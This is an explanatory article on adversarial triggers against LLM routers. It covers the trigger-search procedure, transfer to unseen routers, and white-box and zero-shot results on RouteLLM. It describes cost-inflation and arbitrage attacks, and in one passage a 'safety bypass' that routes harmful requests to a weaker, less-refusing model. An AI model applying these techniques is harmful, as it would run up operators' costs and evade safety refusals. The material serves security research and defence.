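# White-box, black-box and zero-shot transfer attacks on LLM routers

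## LLM routers and what an attacker may know about them

A large language model (LLM) router is a program that reads a query and picks which of several language models answers it. Most routers are meant to save money, so they send a query to a cheap model when they predict that its answer will be good enough, and to an expensive one otherwise. Research on routers mostly considers a choice between two models, an expensive, more capable "strong model" and a cheap, less capable "weak model", although some commercial services choose among more.

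Interest in LLM routers comes from the price differences between models. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) lists a price per million output tokens (words or pieces of words) of $75 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and $1.25 for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Its best router needed about 27% as many GPT-4 calls as random routing to reach 95% of GPT-4's score on a set of open-ended questions. Unify, Martian, NotDiamond and OpenRouter sell routing as a service, and OpenAI built a router into GPT-5, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues note in *RerouteGuard* (2026).

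Some systems choose a model only after seeing answers: they try models in order of price and stop at the first answer that looks good enough. The routers in the attack studies decide earlier, from the text of the query alone, and so text that somebody adds to the query can change the decision. Such added text is a trigger. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, call theirs a "confounder gadget". A universal trigger is one that the attacker puts unchanged on every query. (The gating layer inside a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few sub-networks of a single model, also goes by the name of router and is a different thing.)

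### Score, threshold and calibration

A two-model router consists of a scoring function S and a threshold τ. The score S(x) measures how much a query x needs the strong model. If S(x) is below τ, the weak model answers; otherwise the strong model does. In RouteLLM, the score is the estimated probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. Raising τ sends more queries to the weak model, which saves money but lowers answer quality.

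The scoring function does not determine the right threshold τ, so operators calibrate it on a sample of queries that resembles the expected traffic. They score the sample and set τ so that the share of queries they are willing to pay to send to the strong model scores above it. For a share of one half, τ is the median score. Shafran and colleagues used one half throughout and calibrated separately for each of four routers on each of three benchmarks, which gave them twelve thresholds. Nearly every study of these attacks uses the same benchmarks: MT-Bench (open-ended questions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems).

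How closely a router keeps to its target share depends on the sample used to calibrate it. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at the median score on the benchmark itself, so almost exactly half of their unmodified queries went to the strong model. Shafran and colleagues calibrated on separate queries, as an operator would have to, and the strong model's share of their test queries ranged from 43% to 81%. The share was much further off when the calibration queries were of a different kind. Shafran and colleagues also calibrated a threshold on queries from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. When they applied it to MMLU and GSM8K, about 98% of the unmodified queries went to the strong model.

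The score is therefore not an absolute measure of difficulty, and its scale differs between routers. Zhang and colleagues report median GSM8K scores of about 0.55, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.23 for the four RouteLLM routers. For the router with the 0.23 median, the medians on all three benchmarks are within 0.01 of each other, which suggests that its scores fall in a narrow range where a small change can move a query across the threshold.

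### The four RouteLLM designs

Most of the attack experiments use four routers that Ong and colleagues published with code and trained parameters. All four were trained on records of which of two models gave the better answer to a query. The main source was 80,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, in which a user submits a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. After removing very short prompts and holding some data back, Ong and colleagues had 65,000 comparisons among 64 models.

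On average, fewer than one comparison in a thousand concerns any given pair of models, so they sorted the models into ten tiers by their standing on the Arena leaderboard and treated the top two tiers as "strong" and the third as "weak". They kept only the query and the winner from each comparison. In separate variants, they added either about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost about $700, or about 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers.

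Similarity-weighted ranking converts the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other, and compares it with the embeddings of all the training queries. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into ratings, giving more weight to the outcomes of similar queries. The closest possible match counts ten times as much as a query with no similarity. The fit produces a rating r_s for the strong model and r_w for the weak one, and the router's score is 1/(1 + e^(r_w − r_s)). The router needs no training phase because it solves the fit afresh for each query, but this limits it to about three requests a second, compared with 155 for matrix factorization.

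Matrix factorization comes from recommendation systems, which use a vector for the user and a vector for the film to predict how the user would rate the film. In the router, each language model has a learned vector and each query has its embedding. The router combines the two to predict each model's quality on that query, subtracts the weak model's quality from the strong model's, and converts the difference into a probability with a sigmoid function. For a fixed pair of models, the difference is a weighted sum of the numbers in the query's embedding, plus a constant.

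Ong and colleagues built the BERT classifier from BERT, a small 2018 language model that reads text but does not generate it. They retrained all of its parameters to predict the winner from the query. Zhang and colleagues describe the classifier's output as three probabilities, for a strong-model win, a tie and a weak-model win, and use the first as the score. Shafran and colleagues describe a decision between a weak-model win and the other two outcomes combined. Some queries would rank differently under the two descriptions, but in both the router is a text classifier with a threshold.

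The last design is a fine-tuned LLM, which Ong and colleagues call a causal LLM classifier. They retrained Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to read an instruction containing the query and predict the outcome as its next token. Accounts of this router's output also differ. The RouteLLM paper describes it as probabilities for the labels win, tie and loss. Shafran and colleagues describe a score from 1 to 5. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the router predicts the weak model's score on that scale, and the win probability is one minus the probability of a 4 or 5. The most likely explanation is that the released code differs from the RouteLLM paper, though none of the three groups says so.

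How well the scores track a query's real need for the stronger model depends on the query. When trained on Arena data with GPT-4 judgements added, all four routers clearly beat random routing on MT-Bench. With Arena data alone, they did about as well as chance on MMLU and somewhat worse than chance on GSM8K, because few Arena users ask that sort of question. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) examined the same four designs. According to *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), it found that many routers rely on a query's category. A router of this kind has learned what demanding chat queries look like, and the attacks exploit the difference between how demanding a query looks and how demanding it is.

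The routers take no input from the models they choose between. Ong and colleagues trained them with GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B in mind, then substituted two Claude models and two Llama models without retraining, and the routers still did well on MT-Bench. Both original models are long out of date, which matters for results about cost or answer quality but not for results about whether a trigger changes the router's score, since that score doesn't depend on which models are used.

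### What an attacker wants

Shafran and colleagues name two aims for an attacker. The first, which they class as a kind of denial of service, is to inflate costs for the operator, the business that uses the router to control them. The second is arbitrage. If an application charges X per query and direct use of the strong model costs a higher price, Y, the application's price makes sense only if the weak model answers most queries. A customer who can steer every query to the strong model gains Y − X each time, and the operator bears the loss. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes the same kind of attacker, a paying customer "trying to extract frontier-quality answers at small-tier prices".

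What a trigger must do depends on the attacker's aim. The arbitrageur needs good answers, so the added text must mislead the router without degrading the strong model's answers. A saboteur who only wants to run up a bill can ignore the answers, and one who can send any query hardly needs a trigger, since hard questions would be routed to the strong model anyway. Triggers are useful when the attacker has to reroute a given set of queries.

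Zhang and colleagues assume that the cost attacker can intercept other people's queries on their way to the router and put a trigger in front of them. This is a demanding assumption, and such an attacker could do much more harm than raise costs. Shafran and colleagues assume only that part of the application's prompt comes from the attacker, which is true of any chatbot or coding assistant that pastes the user's words into a prompt.

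Triggers can also send queries to the weak model. Zhang and colleagues study two such attacks: "quality hijacking", which sends hard queries there so that the answers get worse, and "safety bypass", which sends harmful requests there because the weak model refuses fewer of them. Most of the experimental work is on triggers that send queries to the strong model.

Shafran and colleagues coined the term control plane integrity for the property that all these attacks violate. "Control plane" comes from computer networking, and they use it for any system that orchestrates several LLMs, such as a router. Integrity means that adversarial queries cannot subvert its decisions about which model to call. They formalize this with a policy set by the operator, for instance that at most a share ε of queries goes to the strong model. In an unconstrained attack, the attacker can submit any queries that break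 the policy. In an input adaptation attack, the attacker starts from given queries and must alter them to break the policy while keeping the queries, or the answers to them, close to the originals. Rerouting with a trigger is an input adaptation attack.

This definition separates the problem from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that make a classifier give a wrong output. A rerouted query may well get a better answer, but the harm comes from which model produced it. A run of hard questions from honest users also breaks the policy, as does a badly calibrated threshold like the one that sent 98% of MMLU to the strong model, so a breach does not by itself show that anyone attacked.

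### White-box, black-box and zero-shot

Shafran and colleagues define two settings by what the attacker knows about the target router. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the target's algorithm and parameters, which they define as the scoring function, its trained weights and the threshold. In the black-box setting, also called the transfer setting, the attacker knows none of this about the target but does know the algorithm and parameters of another router, the surrogate, perhaps one the attacker trained on public data. The attacker builds a trigger on the surrogate exactly as they would on the target, then attaches it to a query and submits both to the target. The trigger has transferred if it changes the target's choice.

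They add that their black-box attacks are zero-shot, and they mean something narrow by it. For Shafran and colleagues, an attack is zero-shot if it needs no contact with the target until the rerouted query itself arrives there. The attacker sends no test queries, sees no scores and observes no earlier decisions. The first text that reaches the target is already the attack. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "zero-shot" usually describes a model that does a task without having seen examples of it.)

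A zero-shot attacker still needs a surrogate router whose scores can guide the construction of the trigger, and the surrogate has to resemble the target in some relevant way. Shafran and colleagues explicitly assume that the surrogate was trained on data similar to the target's. This assumption holds about as well as it could in their experiments on open-source routers, since the surrogate and target both come from RouteLLM and were trained on the same preference data. An attacker targeting a commercial service with private training data cannot confirm that it holds.

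The attacker does not, however, need to know the threshold τ. Without it, the attacker can maximize the surrogate's score and rely on the target's score rising far enough, but cannot tell whether it did. An attacker who prepares ten triggers, tries each on the target and keeps the best is using the target's decisions, so the attack is no longer strictly zero-shot from the second attempt on.

### A ladder of access

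Other groups use the same terms differently, so it is safer to compare attacks by what the attacker can get from the target before the attack. The four levels, from most access to least, are gradients, scores, decisions only, and nothing.

An attacker can use gradients to estimate how the score would change if a different token stood at each position in the trigger, then search among the most promising replacements. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) do this in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, with a method adapted from earlier attacks on text classifiers. Knowing a router's parameters is not always enough to compute these gradients. Similarity-weighted ranking and matrix factorization both begin by sending the query to an OpenAI embedding model that outsiders can use only through an interface, so even an attacker with every parameter of the router itself cannot compute gradients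 back to individual tokens. Lin and colleagues ran their gradient attack only on the fine-tuned LLM. They say they chose it because deep networks are the mainstream design, while Zhang and colleagues, who repeated the attack, attribute the restriction to the need for gradients.

An attacker with access to scores can submit any text x and see its score S(x). That is enough to run a trial-and-error search that changes one token at a time and keeps whatever raises the score most. Shafran and colleagues build their triggers this way. Anyone who knows the parameters can compute scores, but an attacker may also be able to get scores without knowing the parameters. A service that kept its parameters secret but returned its scores with each answer would be open to the same search.

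If the attacker sees only decisions, each query to the target reveals which model answered it. A trigger that raises the score from far below the threshold to just below it produces the same decision as one that does nothing, so trial and error gets little guidance. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a surrogate to 120 of the target's decisions and developing the attack on the surrogate. Their assumption about access is realistic for many services, which tell customers which model answered because the bill depends on it.

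At the lowest level of access, the attacker gets no information from the target router before the attack. The transfer attacks of Shafran and colleagues fall into this category. So does Tang and colleagues' test on GPT-5, which does not show its routing decisions; they reused a trigger built against OpenRouter. Lin and colleagues also have an attack of this kind. They score queries on their own routers, pick the high-scoring ones, and ask GPT-4o to extract a common phrasing that can be put in front of any question.

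The table places each attack by the access it uses and gives the labels that the studies attach to it.

| What the attack takes from the target beforehand | Attack | Label in the original study | How others describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Lin and colleagues, trigger built with the router's gradients | White-box | Zhang and colleagues: white-box |
| Scores | Shafran and colleagues, search on the target's own scoring function | White-box | Zhang and colleagues: gray-box; Tang and colleagues: reliant on gradients or a known architecture |
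| Decisions only | Tang and colleagues, surrogate fitted to 120 decisions | Black-box | |
| Nothing | Shafran and colleagues, trigger built on a different router | Black-box (transfer), zero-shot | |
| Nothing | Lin and colleagues, phrasing drawn from high-scoring queries | Black-box | Zhang and colleagues: box-free |
| Nothing | Tang and colleagues, OpenRouter trigger used on GPT-5 | Black-box | |

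Much of the disagreement arises because the papers classify different things. Shafran and colleagues call their main attack white-box because they assume the attacker has full knowledge of the router. Zhang and colleagues call the same attack gray-box because the procedure uses only the router's score. Both labels are defensible. Tang and colleagues' description is harder to defend, because the search uses no gradients and its transfer version does not require knowledge of the target's architecture.

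"Black-box" is more ambiguous, because it covers both an attacker who has sent the target 120 queries and one who has sent none. Tang and colleagues fit a new surrogate to each target, so the resulting trigger is tailored to that target. Shafran and colleagues use an existing trigger without tailoring it. Although both attacks are labeled black-box, comparing their success rates means comparing attackers with very different resources.

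The "box-free" test also gives the attacker more information than the label implies. Zhang and colleagues define "box-free" as having no knowledge about the router, but in their experiments they select the high-scoring queries using the same four routers that they then attack. The attacker has in effect consulted the target's scores, along with those of three other routers, before writing the trigger.

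The term "black-box" had two meanings before LLM routers existed. In 2017, Papernot and colleagues published *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, in which they queried a classifier they could not inspect, trained a substitute on its answers, and used the substitute to build adversarial examples. The same year, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu and colleagues built examples on image classifiers they already had and tried them on others without first training on the target's answers. Shafran and colleagues follow Liu's group; they mention that an attacker might try to extract a model through queries, but do not pursue it. Tang and colleagues cite Liu's group as an inspiration, but train on the target's decisions, as Papernot's group did.

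### Counting success

Three rates describe what a trigger does to a router. The upgrade rate is the share of weak-model queries that the trigger moves to the strong model. The downgrade rate is the share of strong-model queries that it moves to the weak model. The strong-model rate is the share of all queries that go to the strong model. Downgrades matter because the attacker usually cannot tell which queries would have gone to the strong model anyway, and so adds the trigger to all of them.

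Write s for the strong-model rate before the attack, u for the upgrade rate and d for the downgrade rate. The strong-model rate afterwards is

s′ = s(1 − d) + (1 − s)u.

Shafran and colleagues found an average downgrade rate of 1.2% when they moved triggers between routers. With that downgrade rate and an upgrade rate of 70%, an attack on a router that sends half its queries to the strong model would raise that share to 84.4%. The strong model would keep 98.8% of its half, or 49.4% of all queries, and gain 70% of the other half, or 35% of all queries. Zhang and colleagues report an upgrade rate of 69.2% and a strong-model rate of 84.6% on a router calibrated to one half, which fits the formula with no downgrades.

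The starting share decides how much a given upgrade rate is worth. On a router that already sends 80% of its queries to the strong model, an upgrade rate of 20% adds four percentage points, and a downgrade rate of only 3% takes 2.4 of them away again. It also sets a ceiling on the damage. Ong and colleagues estimated average prices of $24.70 per million tokens for GPT-4 and $0.24 for Mixtral. At those prices an even split costs about $12.50 per million tokens. A strong-model rate of 84.4% raises that by two thirds, and a perfect attack can no more than double it. An operator who had meant to send one query in ten to the strong model would see a perfect attack multiply the bill by about nine. (These sums leave out the trigger's own tokens and any change in the length of the answers.)

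The studies seldom use these names. Three of them report an "attack success rate", but each defines it differently. Zhang and colleagues use the term for the upgrade rate. Lin and colleagues count only questions labelled "simple" in their data and report the share that reach the strong model with the trigger attached, so a simple question that the router would have sent there anyway counts as a success. They also report the average rise in the score, which does not depend on the threshold. Tang and colleagues report the strong-model rate over all queries, even though their threat model defines success only for a query that the target would otherwise have sent to a weak model.

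The last of these usages can mislead badly when a router already favours the strong model. Tang and colleagues report an average success rate of 0.74 against P2L, one of their open-source targets, but the rate was 0.67 without any trigger. If the trigger switched no queries from the strong model to the weak one, it switched roughly a fifth of the weak model's queries to the strong one.

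## A white-box attack on four open-source routers

Shafran and colleagues released their attack in January 2025 and presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling later that year. They first attack the four RouteLLM routers in the easiest setting for the attacker, who builds the trigger using the target router's own scoring function.

### Building a trigger by trial and error

The search starts from a string of ten identical punctuation tokens. In each round, the attacker's program picks one of the ten positions at random and draws 32 replacement tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary. It tries each replacement in that position, computes the router's score for the 32 resulting strings and the current one, and keeps the string with the highest score. The search stops after 100 rounds, or earlier if the string stays the same for 25 rounds in a row.

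This is a form of hill climbing. The score never falls between rounds, because the current string is always among the candidates, but the search can get stuck at a string that no single replacement improves. The random draws made each run end at a different string, but Shafran and colleagues found that these strings worked about equally well, so getting stuck was a minor problem.

A full run tries at most 3,200 new strings, out of about 10^47 possible ten-token strings for an ordinary vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. For 32 random draws to regularly include an improvement, a few percent of the vocabulary must raise the score at a typical position. The routers' scores are evidently easy to raise with tokens unrelated to any question.

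The program uses only the scores, not gradients, so the same procedure works on all four designs. It also ignores the threshold, even though a white-box attacker knows it. The gradient attack of Lin and colleagues optimizes the trigger on a set of simple questions rather than by itself. Searches that need only returned numbers have since worked on other kinds of model. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) used only returned probabilities to find universal triggers for a closed commercial model that answers fixed questions.

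Nearly all the running time goes into computing scores. With one Nvidia A40 GPU, generating a trigger took about 31 minutes for similarity-weighted ranking, 9 minutes for matrix factorization and 6 minutes for the fine-tuned LLM. Shafran and colleagues also report 9 minutes for the BERT classifier, but they give its speed as 0.8 seconds per round, which comes to 80 seconds for 100 rounds, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Even 31 minutes is a trivial amount of time for a trigger that the attacker can reuse indefinitely.

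### Why a trigger built on no query works

An attacker targeting a single query x searches for the trigger c that maximizes S(c‖x), the score of the trigger followed by the query. To get a universal trigger, Shafran and colleagues leave out the query and maximize S(c), the score of the trigger alone. They then put the resulting trigger in front of every query.

It is not obvious that this should work, because adding an ordinary query x after a high-scoring trigger c can lower the score. Shafran and colleagues found that for some routers, S(c‖x) was lower than S(c) for many queries.

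The combined text can score lower than the trigger alone and still reroute the query, as long as its score reaches the threshold τ. Shafran and colleagues report that if the search runs long enough to make S(c) high, the combined score S(c‖x) exceeds the query's own score S(x). A query already above τ therefore stays above it and is not downgraded, but a query below τ may not be upgraded, because its score can rise and still fall short.

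Matrix factorization gives a rough idea of what is going on. Let L be the log-odds of the score, ln(S/(1 − S)), which for this router is a weighted sum of the numbers in the text's embedding plus a constant. Suppose that the embedding of the combined text lies on a straight line between the embedding of the query and that of the trigger, a fraction λ of the way towards the trigger. Then

L(c‖x) = λL(c) + (1 − λ)L(x),

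and the combined score always falls between the two separate scores. Take a trigger that scores 0.9 by itself, a query that scores 0.15, and a threshold of 0.26, which is about this router's median on GSM8K. With λ = 0.3 the combined score is 0.36 and the strong model gets the query. With λ = 0.1 it is 0.21 and the weak model keeps it. (The two values of λ and the scores of 0.9 and 0.15 are made up for illustration.)

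The sketch accounts for both the score dropping below S(c) and the attack succeeding anyway, although real embedding models do not average texts this neatly and the other routers compute their scores differently. It also suggests that long queries should be harder to reroute, since ten tokens make up a smaller part of the text.

### Upgrade rates

Shafran and colleagues built ten universal triggers for each router. They tested each trigger on the 72 MT-Bench questions that were not too similar to the routers' training data, and on 100 random questions from each of MMLU and GSM8K. None of the test questions were used to train the routers. The routers' thresholds were intended to split queries evenly.

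In the MMLU and GSM8K tests, the prompt began with an instruction about the answer format, followed by the trigger and then the question. This order represents an attacker who controls only part of the prompt. When the instruction came after the trigger instead, the average upgrade rate fell slightly, from 91% to 89% on MMLU and from 98% to 91% on GSM8K.

The table gives the average upgrade rate for each router and benchmark, with the strong-model rate before and after the attack in brackets. All figures are percentages.

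| Benchmark | Similarity-weighted ranking | Matrix factorization | BERT classifier | Fine-tuned LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 100 (81 → 100) | 100 (58 → 100) | 100 (67 → 100) | 73 (57 → 88) |
| MMLU | 90 (43 → 94) | 78 (53 → 90) | 100 (47 → 100) | 95 (53 → 98) |
| GSM8K | 98 (52 → 99) | 100 (54 → 100) | 100 (56 → 100) | 94 (53 → 97) |

The triggers caused no downgrades, so the attacker lost nothing by putting one on every query. The attack failed only on queries whose scores rose too little to reach the threshold.

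The attack fully succeeded against the BERT classifier on every benchmark. For similarity-weighted ranking, the score barely rose during the search, but the triggers still moved 90% or more of the weak model's queries to the strong model, because this router's scores span a narrow range and a small rise is enough. The size of a score increase is therefore a poor predictor of an attack's success without knowing how the router's scores are distributed.

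Both routers that rely on OpenAI embeddings resisted the attack best on MMLU, the benchmark with the longest questions. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 482 characters for MMLU, 334 for GSM8K and 318 for MT-Bench. This is consistent with the idea that a long query dilutes the trigger. But the fine-tuned LLM had its lowest upgrade rate on MT-Bench, where the questions are shortest. Length may matter for some designs and not for others, but it is hard to say more from three benchmarks that differ in many other ways.

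Some of the perfect scores rest on few questions. Similarity-weighted ranking already sent 81% of MT-Bench to the strong model, which left about 14 questions to upgrade. A trigger that fails on one such question in ten would still upgrade all 14 about 23% of the time. The standard errors that Shafran and colleagues report, at most five percentage points for these upgrade rates, measure variation among the ten triggers, not uncertainty from the choice of questions. The overall pattern is still clear, because all twelve combinations show high upgrade rates. Zhang and colleagues also reran the search on the same four routers and got upgrade rates of 86% to 99% on GSM8K.

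Shafran and colleagues also tried putting the trigger after the question. For MMLU they inserted it before the list of possible answers, because a trigger at the very end often led the language model to produce no output. The later position made the attack less effective against all four routers on MMLU, and the upgrade rate for matrix factorization dropped from 78% to 63%. On MT-Bench, it raised the upgrade rate for the fine-tuned LLM router from 73% to 84%.

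They also tried drawing replacement tokens according to their frequency in ordinary text. This lowered most of the rates, and the rate for matrix factorization on MMLU fell to 41%. They guess that uniform draws produce less natural text, which confuses the routers more.

### What happens to the answers

The strong model receives the ten stray tokens along with the question, and arbitrage pays only if they do not spoil its answer.

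To keep costs down, Shafran and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the strong model in most experiments and a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. Llama is the smaller model, but it ranked higher on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard (58th against 88th). They repeated the tests with two less capable weak models, and with GPT-4 as the strong model, though for GPT-4 they used only three of the ten triggers per router. GPT-4o graded the MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10. Scores on the other benchmarks are the percentage of correct answers.

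Each cell below gives the range over the four routers, first without the trigger and then with it.

| Strong model | Weak model | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | 8.3–8.4 → 8.2–8.4 | 61–67 → 64–66 | 44–50 → 63–67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | 8.4–8.5 → 8.3–8.4 | 55–63 → 64–66 | 38–51 → 63–67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | 8.1–8.4 → 8.2–8.4 | 51–59 → 63–66 | 37–45 → 63–67 |
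| GPT-4 | Mixtral 8x7B | 8.9–9.2 → 9.1–9.3 | 76–78 → 81–84 | 62–68 → 85–90 |

Answers improved where the strong model was much better than the weak one, and otherwise stayed about the same. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scores 57% and Mixtral 33%, so rerouting could improve answers a lot. On MMLU the two models score 66% and 64%, and the attack changed little. When Llama 2, which scores 44%, replaced Mixtral, the attack raised MMLU scores as well.

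These figures mix two effects, the benefit of a better model and any harm from the trigger. The BERT classifier allows a cleaner comparison, because under attack it sent every query to the strong model, Llama 3.1 8B. That model scored 8.3 on MT-Bench and 65% on MMLU on queries with the trigger. Without triggers it scores 8.5 and 66%, so any harm from the trigger on these benchmarks is slight.

The GSM8K results are harder to interpret. With triggers, Llama 3.1 8B got 63% to 67% right, compared with the 57% that Shafran and colleagues report for it without them. Adding ten tokens is unlikely to improve the model's arithmetic. A different sample of questions may explain part of the gap, since the standard error of a score on 100 questions is about five points. The gain over the unattacked router is too large to attribute to sampling, but some of it may not come from rerouting.

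Shafran and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the answers, which is how hard the text is for a language model, in this case GPT-2, to predict. It hardly changed, and where it did, it usually fell slightly. The benchmark scores are better evidence of quality than perplexity, which Shafran and colleagues acknowledge is weak evidence because a wrong answer can be fluent and the two models' answers have similar perplexity.

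A few responses began with a comment that the trigger looked like a jumble of characters, but still answered the question. Refusals were very rare. The attack depends on language models having learned to cope with noisy input, which the routers in front of them evidently have not.

### A separate trigger for each query

An attacker with more time can repeat the search for each query, with that query attached. In the white-box setting, this gave an upgrade rate of 100% in eleven of the twelve combinations of router and benchmark, and 96% in the other, matrix factorization on MMLU.

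The largest improvements came where universal triggers had been weakest. For the fine-tuned LLM on MT-Bench, the rate rose from 73% to 100%. For nearly every query that a universal trigger had failed to reroute, the search found a different string that worked.

Query-specific triggers require a new search for each query. If a search takes as long with a query attached as without one, preparing triggers for the 72 MT-Bench questions on the same machine would take about 37 hours for similarity-weighted ranking and about 7 hours for the fine-tuned LLM. An attacker is unlikely to do this to save a few cents per answer. Universal triggers are the practical threat, so Shafran and colleagues use them in most of their experiments and treat them as the conservative case.

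### Forcing the weak model

The same search can lower the score instead of raising it by keeping the string that scores lowest. Shafran and colleagues tried this with universal triggers, and the results varied much more.

The attack worked best overall on the matrix factorization router, with downgrade rates of 67% on MT-Bench, 77% on MMLU and 78% on GSM8K. The rates on the same benchmarks were 29%, 50% and 80% for the BERT classifier, and 24%, 9% and 48% for similarity-weighted ranking. The attack failed on the fine-tuned LLM, with rates of 1%, 5% and 4%.

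The attack backfired and would have raised the quality of service it was meant to degrade. Triggers designed to lower this router's score moved 24% of the weak model's MT-Bench queries to the strong model, along with 55% of its MMLU queries and 21% of its GSM8K queries. On MMLU, these rates imply that the share of queries sent to the strong model rose from 53% to about 76%.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with similar results. Only 10% of the GSM8K queries that the fine-tuned LLM router had sent to the strong model moved to the weak one. They suggest that any trigger, especially one full of rare words, makes a query look more complex. That is plausible for a router built from a language model, which may well treat garbled text as hard to answer. But it cannot be the full explanation, because garbled triggers easily made the matrix factorization router send queries to the weak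 model.

The shortcut of searching without a query may also be a cause. A string that scores very low by itself does not necessarily lower the score of a real question, and with this router such strings often raised it. The reported downgrade experiments do not include a search with the query attached, which would show whether the router resists downgrades or the empty query is just a poor substitute for a real one.

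### The ceiling for transferred triggers

Universal triggers moved an average of 94% of the weak model's queries to the strong model across the twelve combinations in the table of upgrade rates. This is the natural baseline for a transfer attack by the same group, which used the same search, trigger length, test questions and thresholds, but guided the search with a surrogate's scores instead of the target's. Any shortfall from the white-box rate therefore measures how much less effective the attack is when the attacker has to use a surrogate.

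Comparisons with the white-box results have to be made separately for each router and benchmark. An upgrade rate of 70% would be close to the white-box result of 73% for the fine-tuned LLM on MT-Bench, but nearly a third below the result for the BERT classifier.

The ceiling is not a mathematical limit either. The search is random and never sees a real query, so a trigger built on another router could happen to do better than one built on the target. The single-query results show that an attacker with the same access can do much better by using more computation. The white-box rates measure how well this particular search does when it can use the target router's own scores.

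## The same triggers moved to routers the attacker has not seen

An attacker who cannot get the target router's scores can build a trigger on another router, the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. Shafran and colleagues tested this by using each of the four RouteLLM routers as the surrogate for the other three, which makes twelve pairs. For each pair, they put the surrogate's universal triggers in front of the test questions and counted how many queries the target had sent to the weak model but now sent to the strong one. The search for triggers used nothing from the target, so the attack is zero-shot by their definition.

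The table gives the upgrade rates in percent, each averaged over ten triggers. The last column is the average of the three benchmarks.

| Surrogate | Target | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | Matrix factorization | 99 | 66 | 99 | 88 |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | BERT classifier | 88 | 44 | 72 | 68 |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | Fine-tuned LLM | 45 | 81 | 63 | 63 |
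| Matrix factorization | Similarity-weighted ranking | 100 | 82 | 92 | 91 |
| Matrix factorization | BERT classifier | 96 | 56 | 88 | 80 |
| Matrix factorization | Fine-tuned LLM | 39 | 74 | 62 | 58 |
| BERT classifier | Similarity-weighted ranking | 100 | 64 | 76 | 80 |
| BERT classifier | Matrix factorization | 79 | 16 | 60 | 52 |
| BERT classifier | Fine-tuned LLM | 51 | 80 | 65 | 65 |
| Fine-tuned LLM | Similarity-weighted ranking | 100 | 53 | 60 | 71 |
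| Fine-tuned LLM | Matrix factorization | 83 | 20 | 70 | 58 |
| Fine-tuned LLM | BERT classifier | 85 | 46 | 73 | 68 |

The average upgrade rate is 80% on MT-Bench, 57% on MMLU and 73% on GSM8K, or about 70% overall. When the search used the target's own scores, the averages were 93%, 91% and 98%, or about 94% overall. Using a surrogate therefore reduced the upgrade rate by about a quarter overall, and by more than a third on MMLU.

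These averages combine very different results for individual router pairs. On MMLU, triggers built on the matrix factorization router moved 82% of the weak model's queries to the strong model when the target was similarity-weighted ranking, but triggers built on the BERT classifier moved only 16% when the target was matrix factorization. If no queries were downgraded, the strong-model rate would rise from 43% to about 90% in the first case and from 53% to about 60% in the second, where an operator might not notice the attack.

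Triggers built on the same surrogate also vary in how well they transfer. For two of the pairs that target the BERT classifier, the standard error on MMLU is 11 percentage points. With ten triggers, that means a standard deviation of about 35 points around averages of 44% and 46%, so some triggers must have worked on most questions and others on very few. A zero-shot attacker has to pick a trigger without knowing how well it will work.

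Downgrades stayed rare, averaging 1.2%, though the white-box triggers had caused none. Most of the individual rates were zero, so the others must average more than 2%. The attacker can still put the trigger on every query without losing much.

Transferred triggers were also more sensitive to prompt layout than white-box triggers. When Shafran and colleagues moved the answer-format instruction from before the trigger to after it, the average upgrade rate after transfer fell from 57% to 49% on MMLU and from 73% to 64% on GSM8K. The same change lowered the white-box upgrade rate by two points on MMLU and seven on GSM8K. An attacker who controls only part of the prompt may not know where the application will put that part.

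### How much of this is transfer

Some of these upgrades would have happened with almost any string of odd tokens. Shafran and colleagues also tried triggers made of ten randomly drawn tokens, which upgraded about 45% of the weak model's queries on average across the four routers and three benchmarks. They present this result as evidence that searching for triggers is worthwhile, but it is also a useful baseline for transfer, because an attacker can draw random tokens without a surrogate.

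Over that baseline, the search adds about 49 percentage points when it uses the target router's own scores and about 25 when it uses a surrogate's, so roughly half of its benefit carries over to another router.

The share varies a great deal by target. The table shows upgrade rates on MMLU in percent. The middle column averages the three surrogates.

| Target | Random tokens | Transferred triggers | White-box triggers |
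|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 49 | 66 | 90 |
| Matrix factorization | 6 | 34 | 78 |
| BERT classifier | 14 | 49 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned LLM | 68 | 78 | 95 |

The fine-tuned LLM has the highest rate after transfer, but random tokens alone produce most of it. The BERT classifier's rate is much lower, at 49 points, but random tokens account for only 14 of those points and the search accounts for the other 35.

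Several high rates in the main table are close to the random-token baseline. Triggers from all three surrogates reached 100% against similarity-weighted ranking on MT-Bench, but random tokens reached 97%, so these perfect scores are almost no evidence of transfer. Against the same router on GSM8K, triggers built on the fine-tuned LLM moved 60% of weak-model queries and random tokens moved 58%, a difference well within the noise.

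The transfer is clear in other pairs. On MMLU, triggers built on the similarity-weighted ranking router moved 66% of the matrix factorization router's weak-model queries to the strong model, compared with 6% for random tokens. Against the BERT classifier, transferred triggers beat random ones by at least 20 percentage points for every surrogate and benchmark.

### Transfer in one direction only

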